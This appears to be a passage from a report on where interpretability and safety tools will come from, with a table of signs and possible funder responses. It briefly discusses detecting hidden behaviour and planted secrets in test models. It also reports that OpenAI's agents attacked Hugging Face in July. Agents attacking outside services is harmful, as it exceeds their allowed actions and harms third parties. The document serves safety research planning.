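
Several developments over the next few years would be evidence about where useful tools are coming from.

| Sign | What it would favour | What a funder might do |
|---|---|---|
| A technique built for performance finds hidden behaviour in test models with little adaptation | Capabilities research | Pay people to adapt and test techniques, and spend less on inventing them |
| Written reasoning becomes less informative, and only tools built for safety make up for the loss | Dedicated safety work | Fund replacements before the old tool stops working |
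| Explanations of small models pass stricter tests, and the approach starts to work on larger ones | The ambitious programme | Give long grants for work with no immediate use |
| Probes and steering keep beating newer tools on fresh tasks | The pragmatic programme | Pay for datasets and for people who apply simple tools well |
| Assistants make fewer false claims about models as computing power grows | The end-to-end programme | Buy computing power and pay people to design training tasks |
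| AI agents invent a tool that beats a well-tuned probe on a task they have not seen | Automated research | Pay for computing power and for reliable tests |

Researchers could test for the last sign directly by adapting Epoch's experiment. They would withhold a recent interpretability method instead of a training technique and see whether agents come up with something as good. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so this test would be most informative before then. If agents did well, a funder might delay projects that agents could soon do cheaply and build tests to show whether the agents' tools work.

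A smooth curve of improvement as computing power increases would be better evidence for the end-to-end programme than one good result. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* predicts "scaling laws" for interpretability, meaning that developers could use more computing power and predictably get models that are easier to interpret and control. A curve of correct predictions about experiments would be much more convincing than a curve of reconstruction scores, which would be weak evidence given what happened with natural language autoencoders.

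Models with planted secrets would be useful for most of these comparisons because the researchers know the right answers. They would not be enough on their own, since a secret trained into a model in an afternoon may be easier to find than a goal that develops over months of ordinary training.

OpenAI says the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. Growth picked up after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If the growth continues through a year without a major incident, companies may be willing to pay for much of this work themselves. If it fades, outside funders would have a stronger reason to support the work steadily, since researchers can't build and test a new tool in the weeks after an incident.
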